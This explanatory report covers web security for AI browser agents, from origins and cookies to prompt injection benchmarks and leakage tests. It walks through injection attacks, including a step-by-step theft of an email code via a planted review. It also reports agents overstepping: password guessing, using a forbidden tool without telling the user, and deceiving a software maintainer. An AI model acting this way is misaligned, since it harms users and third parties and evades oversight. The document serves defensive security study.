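# AI agents that act on the web for their users: security, authorisation and web standards

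## How the web grants authority, and where an agent fits in

On the web, an AI agent is a program driven by a language model that acts on websites or online services for a user. It can search a shop, fill in a delivery address and place the order. An agentic browser is a web browser with such an agent built in or added. Several browser makers had announced agentic browsers by late 2025, when the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards, held a session on them at its annual meeting. The session outline, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), attributes the security problem to a combination of three things: the language model reads web content that anyone may have written, has access to the user's private information, and can act for her.

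In web terminology, a user agent is software that represents a person to websites, and the ordinary browser is the main example. The term is decades older than language models, and a user agent in this sense need not make decisions itself.

A user might ask an agent to buy a water filter for under $40 from a shop where she has an account, and to save the receipt in her online storage. The task needs only those two accounts, but she is also logged in to her mail and her bank. Whether the agent can access her mail and bank depends on how each site recognises her and on how the browser separates one site from another.

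### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser runs code from every site it opens, including sites set up to attack its user. It keeps that code apart by origin, which *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines as the scheme, host and port of a web address. The scheme is the protocol, such as http or its encrypted version https. The host is a name such as shop.example, and the port is a number, usually left out, that selects a service on that host. Two addresses have different origins if any of the three differs. The http and https versions of shop.example are separate origins because someone who can tamper with unencrypted traffic could otherwise plant code in the http page and use it against the https one. Pages that differ only in path share an origin, even if different people wrote them.

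The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops code from one origin reading another origin's data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user who has a malicious site open in one tab and her bank in another. The policy prevents the malicious page from reading or changing the bank's page, and from reading data the bank has stored in her browser. This holds even if the malicious page embeds the bank's page in a frame.

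However, as Barth explains, the rule generally stops a page from reading from another origin but not from sending to it, because blocking all requests to other origins would also block ordinary links. Any page can therefore make the browser send a request to the bank, though it cannot read the reply.

Browsers also distinguish content that can act, such as a script, which has the full authority of its origin, from content that can only be displayed, such as an image. A customer's review on the shop's page is likewise harmless if the shop displays it as text rather than letting it run as code. This distinction is weaker once a language model reads the page, because the model may treat a sentence in the review as an instruction (an attack known as prompt injection).

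### Session cookies and forged requests

Web requests are independent of each other, so a site needs a way to know that the person who put a filter in the basket is the person who logged in a minute ago. Sites usually use a session cookie for this. When the user logs in, the shop's server sends her browser a short random string, and the browser returns it with each later request. The server looks up the string, finds the matching account and handles the request as hers. *Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the example of a cookie named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The draft suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for such a cookie, so a session can easily outlast the task she logged in for.

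Browsers traditionally attached a site's cookie to any request sent to that site, even if another site caused the request, so a hostile site could send requests that carried the user's cookie. *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) describes cross-site request forgery (CSRF) as an attack in which a malicious site makes the user's browser perform an unwanted action on a site she trusts. *RequestRodeo* (2006) uses the example of a careless online bank. Suppose the bank has a transfer form with fields for the payee and the amount. The attacker's page contains a hidden copy of the form with his own account number filled in, and submits it as soon as the user opens the page. Her browser sends the request with her cookie attached. A W3C draft on cross-site cookies calls such requests "virtually indistinguishable" from genuine ones to the receiving server, unless it takes extra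 steps to check their source.

Sites have two common defences. The bank can put a secret random value in its own form and reject any submission that lacks it. The attacker's page cannot copy the value because the same-origin policy stops it from reading the bank's form. The bank can also set the SameSite attribute on its cookie. Under the strict setting, the browser withholds the cookie from every request that another site starts, so a user who follows an ordinary link from another site to her bank arrives logged out. For that reason, few sites have adopted the strict setting. Under the laxer setting, the browser sends the cookie when the user follows a link but withholds it from most forms that another site submits. Both defences check where a request came from but not who was operating the page.

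### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The session cookie is a case of ambient authority, which is power that a program has merely because of where it runs. Code that can make the logged-in browser send a request to the bank may gain the user's authority there without learning the secret in the cookie. Van Kesteren and Hofmann trace request forgery to ambient authority. The web address in a request identifies what to act on and the cookie authorises the action, but the two can come from different parties.

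Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described this pattern in 1988, before the web existed. Its example is a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep statistics about its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, even though the user did not, and the billing information was lost. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them.

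When Hardy looked for the faulty line of code, the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and checking for the directory would have blocked legitimate uses. His remedy was the capability, a reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. A user without the right to write to the billing file would then have had no capability for it to give the compiler. Van Kesteren and Hofmann mention a web counterpart, in which the address contains a secret, but add that it is no panacea.

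*Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* applies the idea to the browser, which websites treat as the user's deputy. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, applies it to the agent, which acts with the authority of the user's session but can be directed by the page it is reading. Putting an agent in a logged-in browser is rather like giving the compiler its licence. The bank's code stays the same, but its checks are now weaker evidence that the user chose the action.

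### Permission prompts and access tokens

Some permissions are separate from logging in. Before a page can use the camera, the browser shows a prompt that names the site and lets the user allow or refuse access. Browsers can remember a grant, and Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Web* that an agent can be tricked into using one. They set up a travel website and posted a comment on it claiming that joining a certain video meeting would lead to a better summary. An agent in the user's browser, given a legitimate task on that site, joined the meeting on Google Meet with the camera and microphone on. The attack works only if the user has previously allowed Google Meet to use both devices. That permission applies to the site, regardless of whether the user or an agent is controlling the browser.

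OAuth is a widely used framework for letting one program use an account at another service without learning the password. Suppose a receipt-filing app needs to put files in a user's online storage. The app sends her browser to a consent screen at the storage service, which shows the app's name, the account and the requested scope. The scope is a label for the kinds of operation the app may perform, such as adding files but not reading or deleting them. If she presses "Approve", the storage service issues an access token, a credential that the app presents with each request to the service's API (its interface for programs). Unlike a session cookie, which usually allows everything she can do on a site, a token can be limited to a small part of it. As Hossen points out, the grant also outlasts her visit, so one mistaken approval can expose an account for a long time.

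### How an agent reaches a site

An agent that operates web pages works in a loop. Software around the language model gives it the task and the current page, as text, a screenshot or both. The model returns an action, such as a click or some typing, the software carries it out, and the loop repeats with the changed page. The loop is much the same in every product, but products differ in where the browser runs and whose accounts it is logged in to. Some agents don't use web pages at all.

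| Route | Whose credentials the agent holds | Within reach when the water-filter task starts |
|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's own browser | The user's, through her open sessions | Shop, storage, mail and bank |
| Agent built into the browser | The user's, as far as the browser's design allows | Up to all four accounts |
| Fresh browser on the user's computer | None at first, then the user's for each site where she logs in | No accounts, but possibly her local files |
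| Remote browser on a provider's server | None at first, then the user's if she enters them | No accounts, or those that the provider has kept from earlier sessions |
| Direct API call | An access token issued to the agent's software | Whatever the token's scope permits |
| Tool | Those of the page or server that runs the tool | Whatever the tool's function does |

Shapira and colleagues describe agents that run as an extension, in a fresh local browser or in a remote browser. The extension is the most integrated, since it works inside the user's existing browser, with her tabs and active sessions. A fresh local browser starts without her cookies, but she may log in during the task or give the agent a password. Because the browser runs on her machine, it can often open her files too. In one of their tests, an agent of this type read a system file and sent its contents to a server that the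 researchers controlled.

Remote browsers have no access to the user's own browser or machine. What they keep after the first task depends on the product. OpenOperator kept nothing between sessions when the researchers tested it in 2025, whereas OpenAI's Operator could preserve logins that the user had entered. When logins are preserved, her sessions accumulate on somebody else's computer, and the shop still receives a cookie that shows only that she is logged in.

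Agents built into a browser differ in what they can reach, so the "built in" label is a poor guide to their risk. The security company Trail of Bits warns in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that the integration gives agents the same access to data and credentials as the browser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found more variety when they examined seven products in early 2026. The most restrictive ones passed the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive ones appeared to use the browser just as a person would. Their sample also included Claude for Chrome, which is technically an extension and can insert its own code into pages.

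An agent that calls an API needs no browser session. If the storage service has issued the agent a token for adding files, the agent can save the receipt but can't use that token to access the bank. The token can still permit more than the task requires, and the shop may not offer an API for purchases.

A tool is a named function with typed inputs that the agent calls instead of operating a page, for example to add a given quantity of a product to the basket. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets agents find and call tools on servers, where each call has the authority of whatever credential the server uses. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, would let a web page offer tools itself, so that a call could run with the user's session on that site. W3C's *AI Agents and The Web* (2025), the minutes of a November 2025 discussion, records that one attraction of this approach is that the site decides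 what it exposes. It also records open questions about how users delegate to an agent and what duties a user agent has once an AI agent is attached to it.

### Three assumptions about people

One assumption behind these rules is that a person decides what moves between sites. The same-origin policy stops scripts from moving the user's data between sites without her, but it lets her read her balance in one tab and type it into another, because that is her choice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, observe that an agent can itself be an automated channel between origins. Banning all such movement would not work, because the errand requires the agent to move the receipt from the shop to the storage service. The agent should not move a bank statement there, but the policy cannot distinguish the two when an agent carries them.

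The web also assumes that a click shows a person's intent. Permission prompts, consent screens and the shop's order button all rely on this. Attackers have abused it for years through clickjacking, where they put a disguised frame around a genuine page so that the user clicks a button she did not mean to press. Sites can respond by refusing to appear inside another site's frame. As Hossen notes, that does not help against a misled agent, which opens the genuine page normally and presses the genuine button. If the agent orders a $60 filter, the shop receives the same click it would have received from the user.

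The remaining assumption is that a request with valid credentials comes from someone entitled to make it. Request forgery had already shown this to be false, and the secret form values and SameSite cookies fixed the problem by tying each request to the site's own pages. An agent in the user's browser uses those same pages. If it opened and submitted the bank's transfer form while buying the filter, the request would come from the bank's own page, with the user's real cookie and the correct secret value.

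## Why an agent may act against its user's wishes

When a request comes from a bank's own page with a valid cookie, the bank has little left to check. The actions taken in the user's name then depend mostly on what the language model chooses to do. An attacker's text can redirect the model, but agents also act against their users' wishes without an attacker. They disclose information that the task does not require, and some have taken steps that nobody asked for.

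### From page text to action

An attacker might post a review of the water filter that contains an instruction meant for agents. Shapira and colleagues divide such an attack into four stages. The first, injection, is the posting of the text. The shop displays the review as ordinary text, so no conventional security rule has failed. The other three stages are the agent's usual loop. During perception, the model receives the page, including the review, together with the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of earlier steps. During interpretation, it may choose the action the attacker requested. During execution, the software carries out that action using the user's session.

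Injected text need not look like an attack. Shapira and colleagues had most success with "task-aligned injections", which present the attacker's step as part of the user's own task. The text may be worded as a notice that the page is out of date, or as advice on getting a more complete result. Agents that work from screenshots can also pick up instructions from text inside an image, and a tool's description can contain an injection as well as a page. An agent that follows the injected instructions may move data from one site to another or press an approval button.

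Databases once had a similar weakness, for which programmers found a reliable fix. An older web shop might build a database command by pasting the visitor's search term into a line of code, so a visitor who typed fragments of code instead of a product name could change what the command did. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends a command with an empty slot and supplies the search term separately. The database works out the command's structure without looking at the term, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as something to search for.

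A database's code keeps commands separate from data, but a language model has no separate slot for data. Its input is one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), any of which can influence the output. Developers mark which tokens come from the user and which from a page, and they train the model to follow instructions only from the user. However, the markers are part of the input too, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

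An agent also can't ignore everything a page tells it to do. "Choose a size before adding to basket" is an instruction from the shop that the agent should follow. A participant in the W3C session on agentic browsing gave the example of an agent planning a trip. The user might want it to pay attention to an advertisement for a discounted flight, but not to one claiming that her computer has a virus.

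Attackers are already trying this on the open web. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects injections, includes 32,187 test cases with real injections from live web pages, collected between September 2025 and September 2026. That figure does not measure how often the attacks worked. The benchmark also pairs each attack page with a copy without the injection. Even leading models raised many false alarms, so detection cannot easily replace the missing separation.

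### Published success rates

The most detailed figures for browser agents come from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran before releasing it. Anthropic tested browser use in 129 simulated environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. The agent always saw the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had achieved its goal. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario.

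| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5, with thinking | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

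"Thinking" means the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts. Auto mode adds two safeguards outside the agent's model: probes that look for injected instructions in incoming content, and a classifier that can block dangerous outgoing actions. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic tested, always runs at least the probes, so its users don't encounter the unprotected configuration.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the optimistic reading of the zeros in the last column, but it also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A result of 0 out of 129 is good, but the scenarios were not a random sample of real attacks, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even with a random sample, the result would be statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. On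 the other hand, real attackers rarely get to practise against the exact scenario they will face, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

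Attack success rates from different tests are not directly comparable. In an earlier browser test, which allowed 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The later figure of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 came from a test with different environments and attacks, so it does not show that the newer model was weaker.

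Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, which covered connectors to other services rather than browsing. Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x.

A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers, allows a comparison between developers' models. It covers coding, tool use and computer use rather than browsing alone. The organisers chose its 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selecting ones that worked across several models. Anthropic reports that an attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the figures were 2.0% and 20.0%. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while the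 others ran as their developers offered them to the public, with any safeguards that included.

Independent tests from October 2026 also show large differences between models. *ANGLER* (2026) tested web agents against an adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks in response to the results. Attacks placed in the web environment, such as pop-ups, succeeded in at most 0.5% of runs against GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 29% to 42% against the much older GPT-4o. Direct injection, in which the malicious instruction arrives in the prompt, still succeeded in 32.5% of runs against GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.8% against Sonnet 5.5. An attacker who can only post on a web page has less access to the prompt.

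Averaged over all models, agents engaged with pop-up injections in 52.4% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. Counting clicks would overstate the damage, although an unwanted click can matter by itself.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found that attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when a fixed check did. The sample mixes newer models with ones as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so the average is a poor estimate for any current product.

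### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Let each attempt succeed with probability *p*, and let the attempts be independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

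1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in 100.

The formula can be checked against published results. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reported an earlier Gray Swan test. The others come from the Opus 5 system card.

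| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 with thinking, browser test | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

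The formula's estimate is always too high because the scenarios are not equally hard. In the browser test, about 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.70%) succeeded, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

Repeated attacks can break very different shares of scenarios even when the average success rate is the same. If every scenario has a 1% success rate, 100 attempts at each will break about 63% of them. If one scenario in ten has a 10% rate and the rest cannot be broken, the average is still 1%, but repeated attempts will never break more than a tenth of the scenarios.

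Attempts also overlap when they use the same idea. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology on automated attack tools. Once a tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reuse it with new wording. A tester may therefore learn little more from a hundred versions of one trick than from a few.

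The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure can have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. A trick that works against one copy of a model is also likely to work against others, so a single good attack on a widely used agent could reach a large share of its users. In the W3C session, one participant contrasted agents with people, on whom marketing works less uniformly because their biases and defences differ.

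An attacker can target many people at once instead of trying repeatedly against the same person. If 1,000 agents read a poisoned review and the average chance of success is 0.2%, the expected number of hijacked agents is two, whether or not their failures are independent. Independence affects only how the failures are spread across attacks. Each attack might hijack one or two agents, or most might hijack none and a few might hijack hundreds. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, similarly concludes that moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents act more often.

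### Oversharing without an attacker

An agent can reveal private information to shops and their analytics services, which record what visitors type and click, even if no page it reads is designed to trick it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at two universities and the browser maker Brave, calls this natural agentic oversharing and defines it as unintentionally disclosing user information that the task does not need.

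In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants affordable glucose test strips. Her messages reveal that she has type 2 diabetes, is divorced and has $1,000 a month. Only the diabetes is relevant to the search. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing "divorced" into the search box or by searching for products for a single mother, which implies it. The researchers count both as disclosure through content. They count clicking a filter with "divorced" in its name, or browsing a section for single mothers, as disclosure through behaviour. Software that checks only outgoing text would miss the behaviour.

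Researchers wrote 180 shopping tasks, half for Amazon and half for eBay, and mixed relevant and irrelevant details in a chat history, an email or a plain request. Two agent frameworks (Browser-Use and AutoGen) attempted every task with each of three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs on the live sites. The agents overshared in every configuration.

With GPT-4o and Browser-Use on Amazon, the researchers counted about five times as many explicit disclosures through behaviour (905) as through typed text (182). AutoGen took fewer actions, but more of them were revealing. In one set of Amazon tasks, it revealed an average of slightly more than one irrelevant detail per action.

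The researchers then removed the irrelevant details before the agent saw them. Task success rose by up to 17.9 percentage points, but that maximum comes from a single condition, Browser-Use on Amazon with chat histories. Most AutoGen conditions showed no gain, and one Browser-Use condition got slightly worse. The study also reports that overall success with Browser-Use rose from 73.4% to 99.4%, which is hard to reconcile with separate gains of at most 17.9 points. In addition, a Browser-Use task counted as successful if the agent's own model marked it as complete. The result is good evidence that removing the details to protect privacy did little harm to task success, but weaker evidence of how much it helped.

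In a small test with 13 invented users, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0% when the researchers told the agent not to use irrelevant information. They suggest that the instruction may have drawn the model's attention to the details it was supposed to leave out. The researchers call the test preliminary, and 13 cases with one older model cannot establish that such instructions usually backfire. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* nevertheless concludes more firmly that instructions alone are insufficient.

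Commercial agents may do better or worse than these research set-ups. In September 2025, Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet, observed Comet copying users' conversation histories into the search boxes of other sites. The main study measured the same kind of behaviour.

### Overreach

An agent overreaches when it exceeds its task without an attacker telling it to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases from the company's testing and its staff's use of Claude. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. In others, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

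A more serious incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a difficult cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with agents given access to the live internet. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

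Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 20%, involved such actions. AISI traced most of the activity to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. The 20% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often agents act this way.

In these tests, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the task called for hacking skills. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents understood that their actions were real. Its figures therefore do not measure how likely a consumer agent, such as one that shops for its user, is to do anything comparable. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

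The incident shows that a model can pursue a legitimate goal by means that nobody requested or foresaw. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. Consumer agents have easier tasks and more safeguards, but they also meet obstacles, such as an expired login or a page they can't open.

The Opus 5 system card describes two cases of this kind from Anthropic's internal monitoring. During an evaluation, an intermediate version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. In the other case, a near-final version was instructed not to fetch web pages with a certain command-line program, but used it when the permitted tool could not open a page. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged the rule but argued that applying it here would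 make the restriction absurd. It did not tell the user what it had done. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

An enforceable limit is a restriction imposed by something other than the agent's own model, so it holds even if the model goes wrong. The instruction "Do not open my mail" is not enforceable if the agent can still open the mail, because it relies on the model, which processes it along with the rest of its input. A malicious page or the model's own reasoning about how to finish the task can outweigh the instruction, as with the forbidden program. If the browser has no mail session, the agent cannot open the mail through it, whatever the model decides.

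There is good evidence that better-trained models fail less often. On the same browser test, the success rate of attacks fell from 31.5% against Opus 4.8 to 3.70% against Opus 5, and *ANGLER* found that attacks through the page hardly ever worked on two recent models. People accept small failure rates elsewhere, including bugs in a shop's own software. If the failure rate becomes low enough, instructing an agent might work as well as limiting what it can do for many ordinary errands.

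However, a low average is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against a particular agent in a particular setting. Only 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 in Anthropic's coding test, but 29.7% did in the browser test. A newer model can also be more vulnerable than an older one. In *ANGLER*, direct injection worked 39.8% of the time against Sonnet 5.5, compared with 22.5% against the older Sonnet 4.5. A user who receives a new version of her agent therefore does not know whether it will fail more or less often than the old one.

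Training on more attacks does not always help, either. In the research that Help Net Security describes, one tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and another produced 4,282. The researchers retrained copies of a small model on each set and tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as weak spots. At worst, the model trained on the larger set failed on 19 tasks and the model trained on the smaller set failed on 11. The same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers' own method, which rewards variety among attacks, did better, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of those tasks.

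The best published result, 0 of 129, depended on the probes and the classifier as well as the model's training. Without these safeguards, the same attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. The safeguards are outside the agent's model, so the classifier can block an action even after a page has misled the agent. But they can still fail to recognise danger. Withholding a login or capping payments does not depend on recognising it. One participant in the W3C session found it encouraging that defences inside the model are unlikely to be robust enough, because that points towards more predictable controls and away from an endless contest with attackers.

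Training remains important because limits can't prevent every bad choice. Another participant asked what would stop a site from using injection to steer an agent towards a product with a modestly inflated price. A $40 payment cap on a water filter would block a $60 purchase, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying $39 for a filter that costs $25 elsewhere. The user has to rely on the model's judgement to avoid that.

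## How an agent in a logged-in browser crosses the boundary between sites

An agent that can carry the contents of the user's mail to another site can do far more harm than one that overpays for a purchase. The same-origin policy is meant to prevent such transfers, but it works by comparing a script's origin with the origin of the data the script tries to read.

An agent that works through the browser has no such origin. At each step, its model receives the record of earlier steps, so text from one site is still available when the agent types on another. Wang and colleagues call the page that the data comes from the "source" and the page that receives it the "sink".

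### From the shop to the mailbox and back

Suppose a review on the filter's page contains an instruction for agents, worded as part of the order. It claims that the shop needs a code from the user's latest email, and that the agent should enter the code in the shop's public "Ask a question" box. If the agent believes this, the theft takes five steps:

1. The agent reads the review, and the instruction enters its context (the text the model works from).
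2. It opens the user's mail in a new tab. The browser attaches her mail cookie, as it does whenever she visits, and the mail service returns her inbox.
3. The agent reads the latest message, which joins the review in its context.
4. It returns to the shop and types the code into the question box. To the shop, this looks like typing by the user.
5. It submits the question, the shop publishes it, and the attacker reads the code.

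The browser allows every step because no script from the shop has accessed the mailbox, and the shop may read whatever a visitor types into its own form. Yet information has moved from the mail service to the shop without the user choosing to move it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

The instruction could also send the agent to the bank's site to fill in a transfer form. This is worse than cross-site request forgery in one respect, because the agent can read the bank's reply and send it back to the attacker.

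### The objection that people copy data too

Wang and colleagues argue that the same-origin policy was meant to cover only automated transfers, so a user who copies her account number from one tab to another breaks no rule. She sees the data, chooses where it goes and knows that it has been transferred. When her agent makes the transfer, she may have approved only the overall task, and she may never learn what data was moved.

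Kohlbrenner, one of the two researchers behind the Washington study described below, told the University of Washington that attacks on agents resemble attacks on people, but that agents still fall for some that people would not.

The objection does succeed against a complete ban, which would also stop the receipt from reaching the user's storage. Transfers within one origin are not always safe either. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a defence for browser agents, gives an example in which a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile on the same network. A rule based on origins would interrupt the transfer of the receipt but would not catch this leak.

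The boundary between origins was useful because the browser could enforce it without understanding the data or the user's purpose. Once an agent can read data from both origins, each transfer between them requires a judgement, which the model makes by default.

### What seven products could read and do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner measured how far seven products let an agent cross the boundary between sites. They tested the latest stable versions in late January and early February 2026, and several of the products have changed since.

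The researchers' test pages described the tastes of an invented woman called Alice. One page said she liked cats and contained a frame from a different domain saying she liked horses. The researchers asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. A page in another tab mentioned koalas, and a further page mentioned pigs only if the browser had sent the right cookie. The researchers recorded a behaviour if they saw it once, but recorded its absence only after at least three tries in new chats.

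| Product, early 2026 | Read a frame from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed on a page at the user's request | Typed what the page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
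| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Every agent saw the version of the page that the site serves when it receives the user's cookie, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the researchers switched it to a "logged in" setting. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside pages and frames, which none of the others did.

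For the last column, the researchers asked each agent to take any actions the page specified, so they did not have to trick it. A "No" there is weak evidence of safety if it results from the model's training, because a more skilful attack might succeed. It is stronger evidence if the software gives the agent no way to type.

The researchers could not always tell whether a restriction came from the browser's architecture or from the model. Firefox was the clearest example of an architectural restriction. Its agent received only a prompt that the browser wrote when the user pressed "Summarize page", and this prompt contained the outer page's text with no sign of a frame. Copilot also appeared to have no information about frames, but the researchers could not see what Edge had sent it. Claude, Comet and Gemini could type on pages but refused to follow the page's instructions, so their restriction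 came from the model. Ordinary Atlas chat sometimes included text from frames in early experiments and later stopped, which suggests that its restriction may have come from the model too.

### The attack on ChatGPT Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker's page contained a frame from another origin and an instruction for the agent. When the user asked for a summary, the agent included the frame's contents and typed the summary into a form on the attacker's page, as instructed. The form was then submitted automatically to the attacker's server.

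This version has limited use against real sites because many block other sites from displaying them in a frame, and browsers restrict the cookies that frames receive. The attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a malicious frame taking content from the page around it. That is more worrying because an advertisement on a webmail page could be such a frame.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack, and the researchers themselves describe their injection as simplified. The demonstration therefore does not show how often a real attack would succeed, but it shows that nothing in Atlas's architecture stopped the transfer once the agent had accepted the instruction. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found the same access to frames and forms but no working injection.

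In a test of whether an agent could be made to act on another origin, instructions in a frame led Claude for Chrome to change the surrounding page using its own code, but only after the user had confirmed.

Information can also move between sites more slowly, through chat memory. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet what information it had about Alice, and it listed seven animals from pages on different domains. Content from a false page could enter the same memory without any injected instruction. For example, if the user once visited a fake copy of her bank's site, the agent might later give her the fraudster's phone number as the bank's.

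The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In a later Q&A, updated in April 2026, the researchers instead advise caution and single out Claude for Chrome as especially powerful. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, and the researchers rated Microsoft's Edge among the safer products, though they rated Brave and Firefox as safer too.

### Later tests and fixes

Wang and colleagues tested Atlas and Comet again, this time with injections, for a paper published in June 2026. In each run, the agent first handled private information on a mock site, such as a bank's or pharmacy's. It then did an ordinary task on a mock public site, where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal that information. They counted a run only if the agent wrote exactly the data specified in the instruction.

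Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked data from one site to another in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each total covers 50 pairings of sites with three runs each, which is too few to say much about any single pairing. The difference between types of site is clearer. Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, compared with 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages. An attacker who owns a form controls all of its questions, and the user has asked the agent to fill them in.

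These rates are far higher than those Anthropic reported for its newest models, but the models and the task were different. Here the private data was already in the agent's history, so the attack only had to get the agent to write it down.

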